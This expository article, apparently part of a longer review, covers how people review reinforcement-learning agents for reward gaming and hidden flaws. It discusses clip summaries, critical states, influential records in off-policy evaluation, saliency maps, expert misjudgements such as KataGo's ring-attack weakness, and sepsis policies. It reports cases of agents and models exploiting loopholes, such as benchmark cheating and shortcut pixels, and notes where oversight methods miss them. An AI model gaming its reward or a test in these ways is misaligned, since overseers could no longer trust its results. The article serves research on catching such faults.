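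Comparing groups can also miss cheating, because the difference is zero if every model cheats in the same way and equally often. Only MiniMax-M2.5 had stood out on the map, but four other models lost about 12 percentage points each when the Commit0 loophole was closed.

### Moments when the choice matters

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) presents an algorithm that looks for moments when an agent's choice of action could have serious consequences and assembles them into a short video. For an agent driving a car, one such moment is when the car in front brakes and the agent's next action may decide whether there is a crash, whereas changing lanes on an empty road has little consequence.

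The algorithm relies on an estimate that many agents learn during training. Q(s, a) is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical self-driving car. The car's reward covers progress and collisions with other cars, but the designers forgot to include cyclists.

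| State | Best action and its estimated value | Worst action and its estimated value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is empty | Keep going, 100 | Change lanes, 98 | 2 |
| The car in front brakes | Brake, 95 | Keep going, 20 | 75 |
| A cyclist is just ahead | Overtake closely, 99 | Slow down, 94 | 5 |

With room for one clip, the algorithm would choose the braking car.

Amir and Amir tested the method on agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. The algorithm ran 50 simulated games for each agent and calculated the importance of every state. It added clips until the summary contained five, then replaced the least important clip whenever it found a more important state. Each clip was 40 states long, including ten after the important state so that viewers could see what happened next. The algorithm then waited 50 states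 before considering another clip, to prevent overlaps.

The resulting clips can be repetitive. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and contains the braking car, with an importance of 75, and a sharp bend, with 40. If a second braking car scores 60, it replaces the bend, and the reviewer sees almost the same scene twice. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary. The second braking car would then have to score higher than the first, and since 60 is less than 75, the bend stays.

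In the first user study, 40 people recruited online watched clips of two agents, without seeing the score, and chose which one should play for them. They earned a small bonus for picking the better agent. Each pair came from a set of three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. The odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the agent's play. The clips from the start were especially misleading in the comparison that should have been easiest, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

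The advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but a second study with 48 people found it for all three. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat the basic version only on the hardest pair. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On the pair where HIGHLIGHTS helped most in the first study, they were no more confident with it than with random clips.

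These results are good evidence that well-chosen clips help people recognise a more skilful player. But all three agents were trained to do well at the ordinary game, so nobody had to spot a strategy that gamed the reward.

### When the agent's own estimates mislead

HIGHLIGHTS may be less helpful when an agent games its reward, because the agent learned its value estimates from the same reward that may be flawed. In the invented example, the flawed reward causes the car to overtake the cyclist dangerously and also keeps the overtaking out of the summary, since the importance is only 5 (99 for overtaking closely minus 94 for slowing down). If the reward had counted the danger to cyclists, overtaking closely might have had a value of 10. Slowing down would then have been the best action, and the importance would have been 84, higher than for the braking car.

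HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might still include the cyclist because the scene looks different from the others, but that would depend partly on luck. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise the states that people find important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. That should help if one agent is badly trained, but if all of them learned from a reward that omits cyclists, they will probably all fail to recognise that states with cyclists are important.

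Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, make use of the blind spot by having the reviewer look for what is missing from the states an agent treats as critical. They define a critical state as one where the best action is much better than the average action. A single absurd option affects this measure less than it affects the gap between the best and worst actions. If a car's critical states include red lights and pedestrian crossings but not people stepping into the road elsewhere, a passenger should be ready to take over when someone does.

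People found it hard to notice missing critical states. In one experiment, 72 participants looked at critical states from the video game Pong, which the researchers had chosen so that each set contained at most one kind of error. Participants trusted the agent significantly less when it took a wrong action in a critical state, but not when a critical state was missing from the set. Reviewers could compensate by listing the situations they expect to be critical before they look at the agent's list.

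Critical states were more useful for comparing two real policies. Sixty people saw ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute video from each of two simulated cars. The cars crashed at similar rates, once per 700 time steps and once per 640, but the worse car failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse car, but the other two groups did not make that distinction.

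Reviewers can also look for situations where two versions of an agent behave differently. Researchers have paid less attention to this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists eight works on critical states and two on comparing policies. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested the idea in a small grid world where an agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. Participants corrected the agent's actions over five rounds and judged after each round whether the updated agent was better than the old one.

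One group saw both versions of the agent on the board where they had given their corrections, another saw them on a random board, and another saw them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. This last method made people significantly better at telling whether an update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. Without such help, people tended to assume that their own feedback had improved the agent.

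The method chose the boards using the score that defined success in the experiment, which a reviewer of a real agent may not have. With a faulty score, the method might select less revealing boards. But the reviewer would still see the two versions side by side and could reject the score's ranking of them.

### Which patient records should a doctor check?

A hospital cannot let an untested policy treat patients to see what it does. Researchers instead use off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment to estimate how well the policy would do. Reviewers have no clips of the agent to watch, but they can check the records that most affect the estimate.

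Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find those records. A transition is one step in a patient's treatment: the patient's condition, the treatment given, the reward, and the condition that followed. Let v̂ be the estimated value of the policy using all the data, and v̂₋ⱼ the estimate after removing transition j. The influence of that transition is

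Iⱼ = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂,

and its size relative to the estimate is

Ĩⱼ = |Iⱼ| / |v̂|.

If the estimate is 50 and falls to 43 without the transition, then Iⱼ = −7 and Ĩⱼ = 0.14. This is above the threshold of 0.05 that Gottesman and colleagues used, so an expert should look at the transition.

Recalculating the whole estimate for every transition would take too long with thousands of records, so the researchers derived exact formulas that avoid this for several estimation methods. The main method, fitted Q-evaluation, estimates the value of a treatment from similar cases in the records. It takes the reward that followed in each case, adds the estimated value of what the new policy would do next, and repeats the calculation until the estimates account for later steps. Removing a transition changes the estimates for similar cases and, through them, for earlier steps in other patients' treatment. The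 formula adds up these effects for each patient's starting point and averages them to get Iⱼ.

Importance sampling, another common method, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Here the expert reviews whole trajectories, and the influence has a simple form:

Iⱼ = (v̂ − wⱼgⱼ) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of patients, wⱼ is the weight given to patient j, and gⱼ is that patient's total reward. If 101 patients give an estimate of 50 and one of them has a weighted reward of 1,050, removing that patient lowers the estimate by 10, or 20 per cent. Weights can grow exponentially with the length of treatment, so a few patients may dominate the result. Different estimation methods also depend on different patients, even with the same data.

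A transition tends to have a large influence if the doctor did what the new policy would do, the outcome was unusually good or bad, and the records contain few similar cases. Sometimes a series of transitions leads to one unusual outcome, and removing any one of them has the same effect as removing them all. The expert then needs to see only one.

There are three possible diagnoses:

- **The estimate appears reliable.** No transition exceeds the threshold. The estimate could still be wrong for reasons that this check does not detect.
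- **An expert can help.** Some transitions exceed the threshold, and the expert judges whether each is a typical response to the treatment. If all of them are, confidence in the estimate increases. If not, the researchers can reject the estimate, remove the doubtful transitions and recalculate, or limit their conclusions to patients whose results do not depend on them.
- **The data cannot support an estimate.** An influential transition leads to a condition for which the records contain nothing similar to the treatment that the policy would choose next. No expert is needed to reject the estimate, but the gap shows what data to collect.

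Gottesman and colleagues first tried the method on simulated cancer patients, where they could calculate the true value of a policy that gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then stops. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1 per cent of the truth. With too little data, the method found a dead end and the estimate was off by 38 per cent. In two further datasets, the method flagged influential transitions for an expert to judge. The estimate was off by 8 per cent when these transitions were typical responses to treatment, and by 23 per cent when they came from highly unusual patients.

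The researchers then applied the method to data from real intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended whichever of 16 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs doctors had given most often in the 50 most similar cases. The reward depended on the patient's next blood-pressure reading. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions from 346 patient trajectories.

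An intensive-care specialist reviewed the transitions with the researchers. One had an influence of 29 per cent. In it, the patient's blood pressure apparently plunged, but nobody gave any treatment. The patient was alert, produced a normal amount of urine, and had stable blood pressure before and afterwards. The specialist concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal reading, the transition no longer stood out.

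In another case, a patient suddenly deteriorated but received treatment only at the next time step. The specialist attributed the delay to an error in the recorded time. Moving the treatment one step earlier removed the excessive influence here too.

This used a specialist's time efficiently, since fewer than one transition in a thousand needed attention. However, the specialist checked the evidence for the policy rather than the policy itself. A doctor who confirmed all six records could still object that blood pressure is too narrow a measure of a patient's health. The method is also poor at finding errors that run through the whole dataset. If doctors consistently gave a drug to sicker patients for reasons missing from the records, the drug might look harmful, but removing any single patient would change little.

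### Do explanations help people spot a flawed agent?

Researchers have developed many displays meant to help reviewers understand why an agent acted as it did. The best known is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the agent's decision. One way to make such a map is to blur each part of the image in turn and measure how much the agent's output changes.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) provides some of the evidence for showing reviewers saliency maps. In the study, 31 students compared two agents playing Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent had learned to rely on extra "hint pixels" on the screen, so its good play would not carry over to the normal game. After watching ordinary videos, 67.7 per cent of the students thought this agent was mainly following the ball. After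 watching the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7 per cent correctly said it was relying on the hint pixels.

A saliency map can therefore expose a shortcut if the shortcut occupies its own part of the screen. More ambitious interpretations of these maps are less reliable. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

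Atrey and colleagues tested some claims of this kind. One popular claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at tunnels through the bricks, and a saliency map may highlight the area around a tunnel. If the agent has learned the general idea of a tunnel, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when the researchers shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, the highlight became stronger or weaker depending on the tunnel's position. The saliency pattern still changed even when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

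Atrey and colleagues also tested an agent on Amidar, a maze game in which saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the saliency maps stayed much the same, so a reviewer with only the maps could not have told which changes would do the most damage. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot confirm them.

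*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people can work out what an agent is trying to do. It used four agents trained to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One ate dots, one hunted ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as quickly as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose among the four goals, so guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

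| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The two best explanations show what happens over many steps, while the other two cover only the next action. Reward builds up over time, so a single action is often consistent with several goals. Even the chart of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent's rewards were negative.

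People were often confident when they were wrong. When they saw only the next action and said they were "very confident", they were right 20.8 per cent of the time. They also tended to assume that the agent had a sensible goal. With the same explanation, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe in reasonable goals, which would seriously hinder them in detecting reward hacking, but they say the idea needs more research.

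The participants came from a crowdsourcing site and answered only four questions for each type of explanation. Experienced reviewers might do better, although previous knowledge of AI or the game did not predict people's accuracy. The results also provide little evidence about how well reviewers would do if they could watch whole games. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge an explanation by how helpful people find it.

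Other displays show what would have to change for the agent to act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) produced game images altered in this way and asked people which objects mattered most to each agent. Towers and colleagues count it among several studies in which people performed poorly despite high confidence.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposes showing reviewers two courses of action from the same starting point, with the reward for each. If a car earns 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reviewer can guess that the reward discourages swerving. The researchers tested the pairs on a neural network that stood in for human reviewers. The pairs helped it predict rewards, but it remains unclear how much they would help people.

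### Changing the situation

A reviewer who suspects a particular fault can search for it with the tool presented in *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025). The reviewer describes how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the tool finds matching clips in a library of the agent's behaviour. For example, a reviewer can ask for clips in which a car moves from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another vehicle.

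Amitai and colleagues planted a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car in the lane directly below it on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had studied AI looked for the trigger. They watched two videos of the fault and proposed explanations. To confirm or reject these, eight used the search tool and five watched up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

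Half of the students with the search tool ended up with the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched the fixed clips. On a scale from 0 to 3, the search group's average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 during the search, while the clip group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Three of the five students in the clip group had thought of the right trigger but abandoned it for a vaguer answer. One of them complained that watching 100 more videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute".

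The numbers are too small to establish how much better the search tool is, especially as the groups started from different levels. The students' difficulty is understandable, because a reviewer testing whether lane 2 matters needs to see the same arrangement of cars in another lane, and a fixed selection may not include it. The students also knew there was a trigger to find, which a reviewer normally would not.

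A search can only find situations that have already occurred. If the agent has never met a cyclist, the reviewer has to put one in the simulator and watch what happens. Atrey and colleagues recommend first writing down what the agent is thought to have learned and what it should do if that is true. The reviewer then changes the game, not just the pixels, because a blurred or partly erased image may be unlike anything the agent has seen.

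The change should also leave everything else the same. Moving the player, for instance, alters its distance from every enemy and reward, so the reviewer cannot tell which of these distances caused the new behaviour. Agents with memory are also harder to review, because their response to one change may affect their response to the next.

Reviewers can probe a learned reward in the same way. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a neural network to predict the reward in a game where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal block. Saliency maps suggested that the network used only the picture after each move. The agent hides the block when it reaches it, so the researchers suspected that the network simply predicted a point whenever the picture showed no goal block.

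They tested this with pictures that would never occur in the game. When they removed the block, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block and placed the agent on the first, it gave almost 0. With many blocks, the reward was negative.

The reward was clearly wrong, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version of the game with two blocks. In both versions, reaching a block was still the best way to earn more reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the game contained an object that made all the goal blocks disappear, the agent would learn to head for that object instead.

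## When have experts misjudged unfamiliar strategies?

Experts can examine the relevant part of an agent's behaviour and still misjudge it. The best-known examples come from games, where results eventually show whether a strategy works. These examples show how experts go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they are famous for having surprised people.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. AlphaGo played Move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth.

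Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who was in Seoul with the AlphaGo team. Silver recalls that one of AlphaGo's moves shocked Go players, who thought the operator might have made a mistake. Colleagues watching from London spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. The players' reaction was a false rejection only in a loose sense, because nobody had to give a verdict on the move.

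AlphaGo's win was the first evidence that Move 37 was sound, but it was weak evidence because a strong player can win despite a bad move. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned by playing against itself, provided more. According to Silver, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Its agreement with experts on the familiar sequences gave them a reason to take the unfamiliar ones seriously, and top players now study them. Silver adds that players now regard a move like Move 37 as reasonable. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative.

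### Libratus's oversized bets

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play a two-player form of poker in which players can bet as much as they have. Like a reinforcement learner, Libratus developed its strategy without copying human play, although it was not a neural network trained on rewards.

People usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet only a tenth of the pot, or as much as 20 times the pot. In *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), Sandholm says that poker books and folk wisdom treat such bets as bad strategy. Brown explains in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote that many weak players bet everything for no reason, so strong players associated huge bets with bad play and ignored them.

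Professionals had already seen bets like these from Claudico, an earlier program that they beat in 2015. The Robot Report quotes one professional, Doug Polk, objecting that no human player would risk $19,000 to win a $700 pot. He was right about human players, but that did not show that the bet was wrong.

A little arithmetic shows how a huge bet can make sense. Suppose the pot contains P and a player bets B. An opponent who calls risks B to win P + B. If the opponent's hand beats every bluff and loses to every strong hand, calling breaks even when the share of bluffs among such bets is

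q = B / (P + 2B).

With $100 in the pot, up to 33 per cent of a player's $100 bets can be bluffs before it pays to call, as long as the rest come from very strong hands. For $2,000 bets, the limit is 49 per cent. Sandholm told Live Science's *All In* that huge bets suit both the strongest hands and the weakest. The strategy depends on this mixture, so a reviewer cannot tell from a single bet whether it is sound. A weak player who makes the same bet only when bluffing will lose a lot of money to anyone who notices.

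In January 2017, four poker professionals played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. Every evening they received a record of the cards it had held, including those normally kept hidden, and searched the record for weaknesses. After six days they had almost caught up and felt confident. They then tried re-raising on every hand, which went badly. Libratus was repairing weaknesses in its own strategy overnight, but some of the players suspected that it was adapting to each player's style.

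The experts were less able to judge the program because they didn't have the software that shows them an opponent's statistics when they play online. One said that without the numbers you could not tell whether you were being paranoid. Luck affects single hands so much that even an expert can misjudge an opponent for days.

Libratus won by about $1.77 million in virtual money, or about $14.70 per hand. Brown (2018) reports the margin as 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet, here $100. If the hands are independent, the probability of such a result by luck is about 2 in 10,000.

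Dong Kim, who lost the least to Libratus, told Wired halfway through the match that it felt like playing someone who could see his cards. He added that he was not accusing Libratus of cheating and that it was "just that good", Nautilus reports. Afterwards, he said that Libratus used several bet sizes in situations where he had previously thought they made no sense, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*.

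The match showed that Libratus was the better player, but it could have won despite its huge bets rather than because of them. Stronger evidence for the bets is that professionals then adopted them. Brown says that the players left the competition intending to use them more, and that such bets have become much more popular in high-stakes poker. Brown has an interest in the program's reputation, but professionals have a financial reason not to copy a bad strategy.

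### An experiment that seemed impossible

Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated experiments from quantum optics equipment such as lasers and crystals. It searched through combinations and kept useful ones as building blocks. The program was not a reinforcement learner, but like one, it searched for whatever met its goal.

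Krenn wanted experiments that produced complex entanglement, a quantum link between particles that makes their properties depend on one another. One crystal could produce a pair of photons that were both red, both green or both blue, which counts as three dimensions of entanglement. Krenn let the program use two such pairs and assumed that it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found an arrangement that reached ten.

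Dharna and colleagues write that experts initially dismissed proposals like this as impossible. In Krenn's own, milder account, he thought the result should have been impossible but spent several days discussing it with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, all four photons came from either the first crystal or the second, with both possibilities existing in a quantum superposition. The photons' crystal of origin provided the extra dimension.

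Suspicion was reasonable, because a bug in the simulator could have produced an equally surprising number. An explanation that a physicist could check removed that suspicion. The program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s. Krenn had not known about the technique, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Krenn and his colleagues could then extend the idea by hand. They also found that it linked quantum experiments to graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and several laboratories have since observed some of the effects that this link predicted.

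### The weakness that Go players missed

The opposite mistake is to trust a strategy that has a serious flaw. KataGo, a Go program published in 2019, plays far better than any human, and many professionals use it to practise and to analyse games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that KataGo could lose to an opponent that most amateurs would beat. As far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

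Researchers trained a program, the attacker, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could see what KataGo's neural network would do in any position, but it had to play by the ordinary rules. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This worked 99.9 per cent of the time when KataGo played without looking ahead. A Go player might object that the trick depends on the scoring rules used for computer Go, although KataGo had trained under those rules.

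The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture.

The ring attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without look-ahead. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour, the attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

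One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that the team did not run. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

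Pelrine's success shows that the weakness was simple enough for people to understand. Experts missed it because competent players don't normally build the positions where it appears. Studying additional ordinary games would have given them more evidence of KataGo's strength but little chance of seeing the weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) repeated the exercise with later versions of KataGo.

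| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the extra practice | Original | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| May 2023, after the extra practice | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Original with further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New version | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Another new version | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rise from 47 to 65 per cent does not mean that KataGo got worse. The defences made the attack harder, but KataGo did worse against each new attacker than its success against known ones had suggested. A reviewer who tested the May 2023 version only against the original attacker would have concluded that the problem was solved.

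### When winning is not the only standard

In the cases so far, everyone agreed on what success meant, but sometimes an expert accepts that a strategy wins and still has good reason to object to it. Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony trained by reinforcement learning to drive in a racing video game, had to be fast and fair. *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) describes racing's rules of sportsmanship as important but under-specified. For example, when two cars touch, officials often have to judge who was at fault.

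The researchers rewarded Sophy for progress around the track and penalised it for collisions. Penalties that are too heavy make a driver give way too easily, while light ones let it push rivals aside. Lap times alone could not show whether the penalties were right, so the researchers had to race Sophy against skilled human drivers, whose view of fair driving helped to define good performance.

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2020, an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated air combat. It often fired while the two aircraft were flying towards each other. Pilots questioned this tactic, which their training rules restrict because of the risk of collision.

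The pilots may have meant that the tactic is unsafe in training or that it would fail in combat. If the agent is going to train alongside people, the tactic breaks a safety rule and the pilots are right to reject it. But a rule that protects pilots in training doesn't show that the tactic would fail in combat. The simulator also gave the agent exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft might not have. The five victories therefore don't show whether the agent could win under the training rules or with realistic sensors. Finding out would take more fights under each condition.

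Dharna and colleagues describe a similar objection in a fusion experiment. A reinforcement-learning agent controlled the magnetic coils that confine plasma inside a reactor, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the agent had found a new strategy and asked the researchers never to use it again. When the researchers took away those coils and retrained the agent, it could still control the plasma. The physicists had been too pessimistic about what the agent could do, but they were right about the strain, which its reward didn't include.

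An expert can also reject a strategy because it is too risky. Diplodocus, an agent for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk, played Germany in an unusual way that left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspects that copying this opening would improve his average result, but he avoids it because he hates throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Diplodocus learned to maximise its average result, whereas Zijlstra also cares about consistency, so more games would not show that he is wrong to avoid the opening.

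### Can experts learn to judge play beyond their own?

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn ideas from AlphaZero that human players had not developed.

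The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a concept and kept it only if examples of it helped a weaker version of the program play better, which ruled out 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed concepts that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's own games.

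For each remaining concept, the researchers found chess positions in which AlphaZero's best move depended on it. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new positions involving the same concepts. The researchers did not name or explain any concept, so the grandmasters had to learn from the examples.

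In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the detour was not the waste of time it looks like. The weakness allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which together are worth much less by the usual count. Without the weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

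| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters together solved 25 per cent of the positions before seeing the solutions and 47 per cent of the new positions afterwards. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were only four participants. They also suggest that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied equally strange but unrelated positions would help to distinguish these explanations.

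The study is encouraging for expert review because even brief practice seems to have made some unfamiliar moves easier to recognise. But the study counted answers as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's choices, so it could not show whether the grandmasters had learned to notice when AlphaZero was wrong. Go players who had learned to agree with KataGo in the same way might have learned its blind spot too. To test judgement, researchers would have to mix AlphaZero's best ideas with losing moves that look just as strange.

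### What surprise is evidence of

An expert's surprise shows that a strategy lies outside what the expert has seen work. Whether it is also evidence of gaming depends on how often sound strategies surprise the same expert. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 strategies are gamed, and that an expert is surprised by 6 of these and by 27 of the 90 sound ones. Then 6 of the 33 surprising strategies are gamed, or 18 per cent, compared with 4 of the 67 unsurprising ones, or 6 per cent. In this example, surprise is a good reason to investigate a strategy but not to reject it, because most of the surprising strategies are sound. A reviewer who investigated only surprises would miss the four gamed strategies that look ordinary, much as KataGo's users missed its weakness.

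Judging the strange move in each of these cases took more than a closer look at it. Poker players needed thousands of hands and then tried the bets themselves, while Krenn needed an explanation of how the extra dimension arose. In Go, later play vindicated Move 37, but exposing KataGo's flaw required an opponent trained to beat it. The fusion researchers had to remove the misused coils and train the agent again. Each test answered a different doubt, so an expert who finds a strategy suspicious should first say exactly what might be wrong with it. An objection such as "this bet loses money if the opponent calls" suggests a test, unlike "no human would play this".

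## How well do doctors judge treatments recommended by a learned policy?

A hospital cannot try a doubtful treatment thousands of times to see whether it works, as a Go program can with a doubtful move. Anyone judging whether a learned treatment policy is sound therefore has to rely on old patient records and the judgement of doctors. Much of the research on this concerns sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

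Intensive care doctors support the circulation of sepsis patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can be fatal. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, which makes sepsis an attractive problem for reinforcement learning but also makes it hard to tell whether a policy has found them.

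### Why the records don't settle it

Off-policy evaluation that uses importance sampling may base its estimate on very few patients. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment for each condition, a patient counts only if the doctors chose that treatment at every step. If they do so 70 per cent of the time, independently at each step, only about 1 per cent of patients (0.7¹³) still count after 13 steps.

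Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem in real sepsis records divided into four-hour steps. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 counted towards the estimate for a learned policy. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. On one estimate, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' own practice, because the estimate included only patients who had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with.

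Other estimates come from a statistical model of how patients respond to treatment. In this study, survival earned 100 points, death cost 100, and each step of delay multiplied the result by 0.95. For a death rate m and a stay of 13 steps, the value of a policy is therefore roughly

0.95¹³ × [100(1 − m) − 100m].

The doctors' death rate of 21 per cent gives about 30 points, and a death rate of zero gives about 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

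A simpler check plots death rates against the gap between the dose that patients received and the dose that the policy recommends. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, but this is weak evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues found curves of the same shape for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones, so the gap mainly reflected how much the patient had received. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so deaths rose with the gap.

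Learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so the algorithm learned to recommend something doctors had hardly ever tried. Another policy, which controlled only when to put patients on a ventilator, recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had no other treatment available for patients who needed more care, and the overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options. Doctors can question both recommendations without any estimate of the policy's value.

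### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped these descriptions into 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. From the records, the researchers estimated how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward.

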